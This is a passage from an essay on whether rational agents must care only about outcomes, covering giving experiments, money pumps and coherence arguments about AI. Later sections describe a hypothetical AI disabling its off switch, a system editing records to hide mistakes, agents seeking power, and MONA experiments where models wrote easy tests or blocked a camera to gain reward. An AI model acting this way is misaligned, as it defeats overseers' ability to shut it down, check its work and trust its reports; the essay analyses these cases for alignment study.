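The proof also excludes some people who care about results but also about how likely each one is. The mother who would rather toss a coin for the treat than simply give it to either child violates stochastic dominance if we describe the outcomes only by who gets the treat. Similarly, a participant might want the charity to receive a particular amount on average.

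Suppose a donor has 20 francs, wants a charity to get 10 on average, and has an even chance that her decision will count. If the charity gets nothing when her decision doesn't count, she must give all 20. If it gets 20 in that event, she should give nothing. She would give 10 if her decision were certain to count, so uncertainty raises her gift in the first case and lowers it in the second.

Chen and Schonger therefore varied the preset result. In Zurich, gifts rose from 28% at the high probability to 40% at the low one when the charity would otherwise get nothing, and from 20% to 34% when it would otherwise get everything. This is good evidence that participants were not aiming at an average amount for the charity.

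Another possibility is that people don't bother to think when their decision probably won't count, and fall back on a generous habit. If so, they should decide faster when the decision is less likely to count. Chen and Schonger found that participants took about the same time whatever the probability, and that those who took longer did not give less. Time is only a rough measure of thought, but these results don't support the explanation.

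### Later evidence on probability and giving

Researchers who want to save money by paying only some participants have run similar comparisons, though not to test for duty. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, had 1,195 people decide online how to split £1 with another participant. Some were certain to be paid, some had a one-in-ten chance, and some knew the money was hypothetical. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups.

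In *Pay a lot to a few instead of a bit to all!*, Mitani and Hanaki (2025) varied both the probability and the amount in an experiment where more than 1,300 people in Japan could donate to UNICEF. When the amount was 100 yen (about $1), lowering the probability from 100% to 10% or 1% made no difference. When it was 1,000 yen, lowering the probability from 100% to 10% reduced the share donated by about 12%.

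This is the opposite of what happened in Zurich. It still conflicts with the prediction that people who care only about results would not change their gifts in either direction. But it does not suggest that participants valued the act of giving, at least if that value is simply added to the value of the money. Perhaps some of them were aiming for a certain expected income, and so kept more when they were less likely to be paid.

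In Walkowitz (2018), *On the Validity of Probabilistic (and Cost-Saving) Incentives in Dictator Games*, 192 people divided €10 with another participant. Paying only half the pairs, or only one of two decisions, did not significantly change the average gift, but each condition had only 32 givers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. People gave more when they did not know whether they would be the giver or the receiver, but that condition also changes what happens to them if their decision does not count.

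None of these experiments shredded the decisions, so they are not exact replications. But if most people put a substantial fixed value on choosing to give, we would still expect giving to rise in the larger experiments. The evidence for an upward shift comes mainly from Chen and Schonger's own data, and the size and even the direction of any shift remain uncertain.

### Refusing to lie for a good cause

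Researchers can also look for act-based motives by offering people a better result if they do something objectionable. In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) first asked participants to choose between a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer and €2 for another participant. The donation was chosen by 93%, and the paper analyses only those 548 people's behaviour in six situations that set a principle against a result.

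| Situation | Choice that follows the principle | Result given up | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Donate €15 without paying off another player | A €20 donation in place of €15 | 20% |
| Trolley | Leave a donation where it will save one life | Saving three other lives | 22% |
| Group donation | Support a donation that others have already cancelled | €2 for another participant | 32% |
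| Traffic lights | Wait at red lights on a screen | About €2 for oneself | 37% |
| Lie | Tell another participant the truth | The €15 donation | 39% |
| Statement | Refuse to declare support for destroying the environment | The €15 donation | 44% |

The group donation is a particularly clear case because the money for the charity is already gone, so supporting the donation anonymously achieves nothing and costs another participant €2. Nearly a third of people still supported it. Confusion is unlikely to explain this. When Bénabou and colleagues gave 122 other people versions in which the principle and the better result favoured the same choice, between 88% and 96% made that choice in each situation.

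People may also refuse because they doubt that the promised result will happen. In the first study of *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, participants read moral dilemmas stating that certain outcomes "will" follow, but mostly gave those outcomes a probability below 100%. Their estimates also correlated with their choices. So someone who won't sacrifice one person to save five may doubt that the five would survive. This doubt matters most in hypothetical trolley cases, and much less for a €15 donation that the experimenters have promised to pay.

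Bénabou and colleagues carried out only one decision from each session, apart from some of the trolley choices, so most decisions had a fairly small chance of counting. Chen and Schonger's argument implies that people who weigh principles against results will follow their principles more often in this situation than they would if every decision counted. The table's percentages may therefore overestimate how often people would do so if they were sure of the results.

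The trolley choice gives a partial check on this. The donation was hypothetical for some participants, while for others their choice had a 10% chance of taking effect. If people weighed the act against the lives at stake, more of them should have followed the principle when no lives depended on it. But 21% followed it in the hypothetical version and 24% in the real one, and the difference was not significant. The experiment had enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

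About 10% of people never chose the principle over the result, and almost nobody chose it in five or six of the situations. People's choices in one situation did little to predict their choices in another, since no correlation between situations exceeded 0.2. Bénabou and colleagues conclude that there are no stable deontological types and that both principles and results influence people.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants to give each person a single weight for principles in general. It is less of a problem for a utility function like Abe's, which penalises one type of act. Abe can take promises very seriously and still not mind walking through a red light on a screen. People's choices were not simply random either, because their answers to the lifesaving trolley problem and the classical one with train tracks, given a week apart, had a correlation of 0.5.

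### Kantian motives in games

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. In 2013, the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull turned a version of this idea into a utility function. A player gives some weight m to the payoff she would get if the other player acted as she does, and the remaining weight to the payoff she actually gets.

We can apply this to the twins' prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. Suppose one twin expects her sister to defect. Defecting scores 1, since she gets 1 and would also get 1 if both defected. Cooperating gets her 0 but would get her 3 if both cooperated, so it scores

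(1 − m) × 0 + m × 3 = 3m,

so she cooperates if m is above one third. She would need the same weight if she expected her sister to cooperate, because cooperating would then score 3 and defecting 4 − 3m.

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimated such weights from people's choices in laboratory games. They included other motives in the same model, since a person may also cooperate because she dislikes unequal payoffs. They found that two or three types of people describe the participants well, and that every type combines some Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead of the other player, of being behind, or of both. In an earlier version (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2021), they found two types, one of which was both spiteful and Kantian.

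These estimates are evidence that people care about more than actual payoffs, although the estimated size of each motive depends on which other motives the model includes. If the other twin is going to defect, cooperating will not cause the payoff from mutual cooperation, so that payoff is not part of the act's narrow outcome. But the motive still differs from Dora's, because the value it gives to cooperating depends on how well things would go if both players cooperated.

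### Warm glow and self-image

In 1990 the economist James Andreoni suggested that people get utility from their own contribution to a cause, which economists call a warm glow, as well as from the total that the cause receives. A warm glow could explain a shift in Chen and Schonger's test, depending on when people feel it.

If a participant feels the glow only when her money reaches the charity, the glow is another result that depends on her decision taking effect. Its expected value falls in proportion to p, and her choice should not change. But if she feels the glow as soon as she seals the envelope, she has it even if the experimenters shred her decision. A glow worth 4 would then make her switch at p = 0.4, as if she valued the act for its own sake.

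In that case her generosity does have a narrow outcome, because choosing to give causes a pleasant feeling. Shredding the envelope removes a decision's effects on other people, but not its effects on the person who made it. Chen and Schonger count warm glow among the consequences in their introduction, but later say it can be either a consequentialist or a deontological motive. The test can't be used to distinguish these two motives when the feeling comes from the choice itself.

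Self-image raises a similar problem. In Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's 2011 model, people are unsure of their own values and infer them from what they do. Someone may refuse to lie to keep thinking of herself as honest. Bénabou and colleagues point out that people who care only about consequences can then behave as though some values were sacred to them. For such a person, the act is useful as evidence about herself, which need not be true of acts that have symbolic utility in Nozick's sense.

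Self-image explains the shift less easily than warm glow does. Choosing to give away 20 francs when there is only a 1% chance of having to pay is weak evidence of generosity, and a participant who realises this should get little reassurance from it. If the reassurance shrank in proportion to p, her choice would not depend on p. Self-image could still produce a shift if people gave themselves nearly full credit for decisions that would probably cost them nothing, which seems plausible.

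We could only separate duty from these motives by removing the feeling while keeping the act. For example, we could ask whether someone would still give if she knew that she would feel nothing and forget her decision at once. A person who gives for the glow or the reassurance would then have no reason to give, but Dora still would. None of the experiments above comes close to removing the feeling in this way.

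### Broad outcomes in the shredding test

If better experiments confirmed the shift and ruled out warm glow and self-image, we would know that narrow outcomes can't explain everyone's choices, because a model that attaches utility only to what an act causes predicts no shift. This would be a discovery about human motives, since the experiments could have turned out otherwise.

It would not show that these people fail to maximise expected utility. In the first example, the woman's choices fit a utility function on broad outcomes:

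| | The decision takes effect | The experimenters shred it |
|---|---|---|
| She chose to keep the money | 10 | 0 |
| She chose to give it away | 4 | 4 |

The expected utility is still 10p for keeping the money and 4 for giving it away. But the proof that her choice should stay the same no longer applies, because it relies on a shredded decision having the same outcome whatever she chose. On this description, a shredded decision has two possible outcomes, one in which she chose to keep the money and one in which she chose to give it away.

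Chen and Schonger call preferences consequentialist if a utility function on payoffs alone can represent them, so by their definition a subject who also cares about the act itself does not have consequentialist preferences. Someone who counts her choice as part of the outcome can accept all the data and still call her a consequentialist. If he lets outcomes include anything, he can say this whatever the experiment finds, because some utility function fits any behaviour. Even if he allows only a fixed value for the act, which the data could refute, he cannot learn from the experiment whether to call that value part of an outcome.

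The experiment would not distinguish Abe from Dora either. If both switch at 0.4, their envelopes would contain the same decisions at every probability, though we could still infer how much the act counts for each of them relative to the money.

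## Do exploitation arguments show that rational agents optimise outcomes?

One might accept that Abe and Dora value keeping a promise, but think this is irrational because other people could exploit it. The usual model for this kind of argument is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves her worse off than when she started. Suppose a collector prefers a green stamp to a red one, a blue one to a green one, and a red one to a blue one. She will always pay 1 to swap her stamp for one she prefers. She starts with a red stamp and 100 in cash, and a dealer offers her three trades.

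| | Stamp she then has | Cash she then has |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Red | 100 |
| She pays 1 to swap red for green | Green | 99 |
| She pays 1 to swap green for blue | Blue | 98 |
| She pays 1 to swap blue for red | Red | 97 |

She ends with the stamp she began with and 3 less in cash. The dealer can repeat the trades until she runs out of money. Her preferences, like the cautious gambler's choices, violate Transitivity, so no utility function on stamps and cash fits them.

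### Planning ahead

The collector can do better if she knows which offers are coming. Suppose the dealer will make each offer only if she has accepted the one before. She knows that once she has the blue stamp she will pay to swap it for the red one, so accepting the second offer means ending up with red. She would rather keep green, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has then paid 1 for a stamp she prefers to her old one.

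The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that a more persistent dealer can still exploit her. This dealer makes three offers whatever she does, each time offering the colour she prefers to the one she has. She will certainly accept the last offer. If she still has red at the second offer, she will end up with green if she refuses and blue if she accepts. She prefers blue, so she accepts. By the same reasoning, she would accept the second offer whichever colour she had. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to two swaps and a blue stamp, while accepting it leads to three swaps and a red one. She prefers red to blue, so she accepts and loses 3, even though she foresaw every step.

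This is a good argument against cyclic preferences, at least for someone who may meet such a dealer and can't commit herself to refusing. But it doesn't show what the collector should care about. She could escape the pump by reversing any one of her three preferences, or by starting to care about something other than stamps and cash. The missing 3 is a loss only because she would rather have it, other things being equal. If she enjoyed trading and thought three swaps were worth the fee, she would have lost nothing.

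### Consistent preferences over histories

Abe's aunt once gave him a red stamp, and he promised her that he would never part with it. A dealer now offers him an identical stamp and 5 in cash in exchange. If we look only at the final state, Abe would have the same kind of stamp and more money, so he seems to be throwing away 5 by refusing. But Abe ranks whole histories, and his utility function is

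u(h) = money gained by the end of h − 30 × (number of promises Abe breaks in h).

Refusing scores 0 and accepting scores 5 − 30 = −25, so he refuses.

Abe gives up money to keep his word, but nobody can use this to pump money out of him. To exploit Abe, a dealer would have to lead him through a series of trades to a history that he ranks below another he could certainly have had. If Abe plans ahead with a fixed utility function, he never chooses such a series. When he gives up money to keep his word, he gets something he ranks higher in return, like someone who buys a concert ticket.

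The argument assumes that the utility function stays the same over time. This excludes the constraint we used earlier to match Nozick's strict view, where the penalty applied only to the present act. Suppose Abe must repay a loan tomorrow, and repaying it will lower welfare by 20. Today, defaulting tomorrow carries no penalty, so he would pay 1 to lock the money away and make repayment impossible. Tomorrow, defaulting will be his present act and will carry a penalty of 30, so he will pay 1 to unlock the money and then repay the loan. He ends up 2 poorer than if he had left the money alone.

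Abe could avoid this problem by foreseeing that he would unlock the money, or by treating the decision to lock it away as already a breach of his promise. But the problem is still a disadvantage of having a ranking that changes from day to day. It comes from the change and not from caring about acts, because a person who cared only about money would have the same problem if their ranking of outcomes changed overnight.

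### Coherence and goal-directed behaviour

Exploitation arguments have become prominent in discussions of AI because some researchers use them to predict what very capable systems will be like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argues that violating the axioms leads to wasteful or self-defeating behaviour, and that strong enough optimisation will remove any such behaviour that people can easily predict. We should therefore expect a sufficiently optimised system to look coherent to us. People often extend the argument by claiming that a coherent system maximises a utility function, and so will try to bring about some outcome on the largest possible scale, with no side constraints.

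Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, denied that coherence entails goal-directed behaviour. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, summarises Shah's argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed, as a robot that only twitches does.

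Any behaviour maximises some utility function, which makes formal consequentialism's claim trivial. Shah uses the same fact to show that nothing alarming follows from the claim that a system maximises utility. Both conclusions are right, so anyone who wants to predict a system's behaviour has to say what its utility function may depend on.

The axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment, including preferences between options nobody ever offers her, whereas Yudkowsky's prediction concerns what we would observe a system doing over time. To connect them, we have to decide what the outcomes of the system's observed choices are. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), examines two options, which are whole histories of the universe (he calls these world-trajectories) and momentary states of it.

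If outcomes are histories, no series of choices is incoherent. Ngo's example is someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return. She looks like the collector, but she may assign more utility to histories in which she travels in a circle.

If outcomes are momentary states, her trip looks incoherent, provided that she could have stayed where she was. But treating outcomes as momentary states also excludes some sensible goals. Suppose you want to write a book that will have at least one reader every year for the next thousand years. There may be no momentary state that contains enough information to settle whether you have succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole piece and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing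 that she had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who follow deontological rules also care about histories rather than states, and that almost everyone follows such rules to some extent.

Ngo adds that the traveller never returns to quite the same state, because she is slightly older, remembers the journey and may be sunburnt. The axioms don't exclude differences this small, so even if outcomes are states, she can count San Francisco before and after the trip as different outcomes. This is again the problem of individuating outcomes, and Broome's remedy of asking which differences could justify a preference would also apply here. Ngo prefers to predict behaviour using Shah's admittedly subjective notion of goal-directedness instead of formal coherence. He has since said that he is no longer confident that his two definitions are useful, though he stands by the general argument.

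### Simple utility functions

A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that most of these utility functions are too contrived to take seriously. *Consequentialists*, a LessWrong post that tries to explain Yudkowsky's view, concedes that some utility function fits even a rock. It proposes giving more weight to simpler utility functions, and calling something an agent to the extent that a simple one predicts its behaviour. If you put a hundred-dollar bill on a rock, the rock doesn't use it, and anyone can take it away. Nearly every agent could use a hundred dollars, whatever its goals, so the rock's behaviour is poor evidence that it has goals.

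This deals well with the rock and the twitching robot. How simple a function is depends partly on the language we write it in, but the post points out that we accept similar judgements elsewhere, for example when a statistician chooses a reasonable starting probability. However, the restriction doesn't exclude Abe. "Money minus 30 for each promise he breaks" is a short description, and it predicts his behaviour better than any function of money alone. So simplicity helps us tell agents from rocks, but it doesn't help us tell whether an agent cares only about final states or also about what it does.

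Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that these arguments still create some pressure towards having goals. This seems right for an agent like the collector, who has a reason to change because she can recognise that losing money is bad by her own standards. The pressure therefore depends on what the agent already cares about. Abe loses nothing by his own standards when he refuses the dealer's 5, so he has no reason of this kind to stop caring about promises.

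### Thornley's objection to the theorems

So far we have assumed that an agent must satisfy the axioms to avoid exploitation. Thornley disputes this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He says that writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", according to which any agent we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a strategy that some other available strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. He thinks no such theorems exist.

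Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem illustrates his point. It isn't about trading or losing money, so it can't by itself show that an agent who violates an axiom will lose money. Showing that requires a separate argument for each axiom, and the argument for Completeness is weak.

Suppose someone has an offer of a job in Paris but could take one in Rome instead, and regards neither job as at least as good as the other. She would rather have the Paris job than the same job with a salary 1,000 lower. She might give up Paris for Rome, since she doesn't think Rome is worse, and then give up Rome for the Paris job at the lower salary, since she doesn't think that is worse than Rome either. She would then have lost 1,000 in salary for nothing.

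She can prevent this by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She may still give up the better-paid job in Paris for the one in Rome, but she won't then accept the worse-paid job in Paris. Her preferences remain incomplete, and nobody can exploit her. What she will accept depends on what she has been offered before, but this is no more irrational than Abe's refusal to part with a stamp because of a promise he made years ago.

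Critics of Thornley reply that he defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky uses the phrase loosely for results showing, roughly, that we can regard an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour as having a certain kind of coherence. Such results exist, and money pumps are among the reasons to care about them. But under the looser definition we still have to ask, in each case, what behaviour is self-defeating and why, and Thornley argues that nobody has answered this satisfactorily for Completeness.

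### Waste and missed gains

One possible answer is that a system can waste resources even if nobody exploits it. *Consequentialists* argues that the main benefit of coherence is ordinary efficiency, since animals did not evolve among clever traders looking to exploit them. An animal that uses its energy on hunts with poor returns and ignores hunts with good ones will starve sooner than a rival that values energy at the same rate everywhere. Similarly, an aid agency that pays 5,000 to save a life in one programme but refuses to pay 3,000 to save one in another could save more lives for the same money.

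*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* applies a similar thought to incomplete preferences. One speaker grants that anything that controls valuable resources will avoid giving them away, but sees no equally strong reason for it to avoid preferences that depend on the path it has taken. The other replies that a system with such preferences will pass up free gains.

Suppose two business partners, Bert and Carl, must both approve any deal. Tomorrow they will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. The first would gain Bert 10 and lose Carl 1, and the second would do the reverse. If each vetoes any offer that would lose him money, they will refuse whichever offer comes and gain nothing. If they agree today to accept either offer, each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Nobody can pump money out of partners who use their vetoes, but these partners do worse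 than they would by agreeing in advance.

This is a better argument for Completeness than the money pump, because the rule that saved the job-seeker doesn't help the partners. But the argument still requires the partners to want something that the agreement would give them more of. Someone who thinks friendship and knowledge are incomparable may not see trading one for the other as a gain at any exchange rate. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an agent should have a complete ranking, and Abe already has one that includes his promises.

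Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, deliberately uses incomplete preferences. He proposes training AI systems to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they will not resist when people shut them down. Such a system has no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. Thornley proves that this, together with some other conditions, leads the system to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

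For example, suppose a system can spend some of its resources on disabling its off switch, with the following results.

| | Utility if it runs briefly | Utility if it runs for long | Probability that it runs for long |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| It disables the switch | 8 | 18 | 0.9 |

Ordinary expected utility favours disabling the switch, since disabling it gives 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 18 = 17 and leaving it alone gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. But disabling it lowers utility by 2 at either length, so a system that ignores the probabilities in the last column leaves the switch alone. It can still choose efficiently between ways of doing its work. The proof therefore describes an agent that optimises in one respect but not in another, though whether training can produce such preferences is a further question.

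### Selecting acts by their effects

Yudkowsky and others have a different argument, which doesn't depend on any of the theorems. An article on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment, uses "consequentialism" to mean predicting the results of various actions, ranking those results, and picking an action that leads to a highly ranked one. For example, you go to the airport because you expect going there to get you to Oxford, not because you like airports. This is a claim about how someone finds the means to her ends, whether those ends are good or bad.

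The argument is that only something that chooses actions by their expected outcomes could reliably achieve difficult and distant results. Very few of the possible sequences of actions end with a working power station. A builder can't find one of them by doing whatever seems good in itself at each moment. She might follow instructions, but whoever wrote them must have worked out what they would lead to. Arbital extends this to processes without a mind. Spiders don't calculate how many flies a web will catch, but natural selection has favoured spiders whose webs caught flies, so the webs look designed for their effects.

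We might describe a weak chess program as tending to control the centre of the board. According to Arbital, such descriptions become less useful as the program improves, because it gives up the centre whenever another move is more likely to win. Eventually, all we can say about its next move is that it will help to win the game.

*General agents need world models* supports part of this argument. It proves that if an agent does well enough at a large set of simple goals, such as steering its surroundings into a particular state, one can reconstruct an approximate model of how those surroundings respond to actions from the agent's behaviour alone. The model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better or can achieve more complex goals. The proof doesn't assume that the agent is rational. So anything with a wide enough range of abilities must, in some form, have the information it needs to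 predict the effects of its actions.

Arbital also warns that it may be hard to remove this way of choosing without removing what makes a system useful. If an AI system only answered questions, people would ask it for plans and then carry them out. A system that only imitated humans would still have to represent planning somewhere, because humans plan.

All this makes a convincing case that a capable agent must choose its means by their effects, but it doesn't show that the agent cares only about effects. A builder who refuses to pay bribes still has to predict which design will stand up and which supplier will deliver on time. Her refusal rules out every plan that involves a bribe, but she loses little if there are good plans without one. Likewise, a chess program considers only legal moves, however strong it becomes.

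In a comment under the Arbital article, Eric Rogstad imagines two superhuman chess programs, one daring and one very cautious. An expert could tell them apart by their style but couldn't beat either. This seems possible whenever several moves are about equally good. An agent can then have preferences about how it wins without winning less often.

A more worrying problem is what Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy. If we forbid one way of reaching a result, the next best way is often very similar. For example, if a system wants to hide its mistakes and we forbid it to delete the records of them, it may edit the records instead. A more capable system will find more such alternatives, and we can't list them all in advance. This is a strong objection to forbidding particular acts while leaving the system's goal unchanged. It has less force against a system that doesn't want to deceive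 people, because that system would count editing the records against a plan for the same reason as deleting them.

### Future states and other preferences

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument but limits its scope. He agrees that an agent that cares about future states of the world should act as though it were maximising a utility function over those states, since otherwise it would do worse by its own standards. But he argues that an agent can have other preferences as well. He considers an agent that searches through possible plans, and takes its preferences to be whatever it is trying to maximise in that search. These need not be only about a plan's final result, so the agent can also prefer plans in which it behaves in certain ways.

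*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* similarly classifies agents by whether they assign utility to their environment, their internal states or their actions. It suggests that very few natural agents care only about their actions, and gives deontologists and a robot that just wants to twitch as examples. A utilitarian who accepts side constraints is a mixed type, since she cares about both her environment and her actions. Most deontologists would be mixed too, because they also want to help people where no rule forbids it.

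Some of Byrnes's critics say that a preference about histories is still a preference about consequences, since histories are part of what happens in the world. This repeats the earlier dispute about how broadly to define outcomes, and it makes no difference to what the agent would do. Another critic raises an objection that does concern behaviour, citing work by Alex Turner which found that preferences over histories could make agents seek power even more than preferences over states do.

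Suppose the twitching robot wants its history to contain as many of its own twitches as possible. It values only its own actions, yet it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Abe's penalty gives him no such reason, because he breaks no promises if he can't act. So attaching utility to acts doesn't make an agent harmless. It matters whether the agent wants to perform as many acts of some type as it can, or only to avoid performing them.

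### A trader that obeys the law

An example from the online debate about these arguments combines a rule with high ability. A trading system, A, always makes whichever trade it expects to be most profitable, legal or not. We define a second system, B, by giving its options the following utilities.

| | B copies A's trade | B makes no trade | B does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would make a legal trade | 1 | 0 | 0 |
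| A would make an illegal trade | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B maximises a utility function, so its preferences are as consistent as A's. It trades as well as A whenever A would stay within the law, and it never trades illegally. A competent system that maximises utility can therefore have side constraints.

B also avoids the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose A's favourite trade is illegal and would earn 100, while a slightly different trade is just within the law and would earn 98. If we gave A a filter that removed illegal trades, it would make the second trade. B would make no trade and earn nothing, because it doesn't look for the next best trade. It gives up some legal profit, but it has no tendency to search for loopholes.

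B would be harder to build than to describe. Its designers could measure profit every day but might wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal, so they would have much poorer feedback about the law than about the market. They would also have to build A first, or at least something that could predict A's trades, and building A is already a risk if A is dangerous. B's skill also still comes from A, which selects its trades by their results, consistent with Arbital's argument.

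### Rewarding acts by approval

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed to avoid some of these difficulties. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to take actions that lead to high reward in the long run, so the system may learn an early action whose only purpose is to make reward easier to get later. MONA instead reinforces each action only according to its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future.

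In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. It did not learn this with MONA, because its reward for writing tests did not depend on whether the later code passed them. In another experiment, a simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera so that it could push in more boxes, but with MONA it pushed in only one, as intended.

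These tasks were small and artificial, and the system won't learn a useful early action if the overseer can't see why it is useful. Outcomes still matter in MONA, because the overseer approves of actions partly for what she expects them to achieve. But the system gets its long-term guidance from her judgement of each action, not from whether the plan eventually succeeds.

Developers can also state a constraint in words. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants its Claude models to have. It includes a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of killing large numbers of people. The constitution presents these as restrictions on Claude's own actions, not as goals for Claude to promote. For example, Claude should never assist an attack with biological weapons, but the constraint doesn't require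 it to do whatever would prevent such attacks.

Under the constitution, Claude is not meant to weigh hard constraints against other considerations, so they resemble Nozick's side constraints more than Abe's penalty. Claude can always satisfy all the constraints at once by refusing to act, so they never remove every option, as an absolute filter may. Claude is also meant to respect a constraint now even when doing so will predictably lead to retraining that makes it violate one later, which makes these the strict kind of constraint that applies only to the present act. Anthropic acknowledges that the constraints may sometimes give the wrong answer, and accepts this for the sake of reliability. The constitution records what Anthropic intends, and we would need separate evidence to know how far training achieves this.
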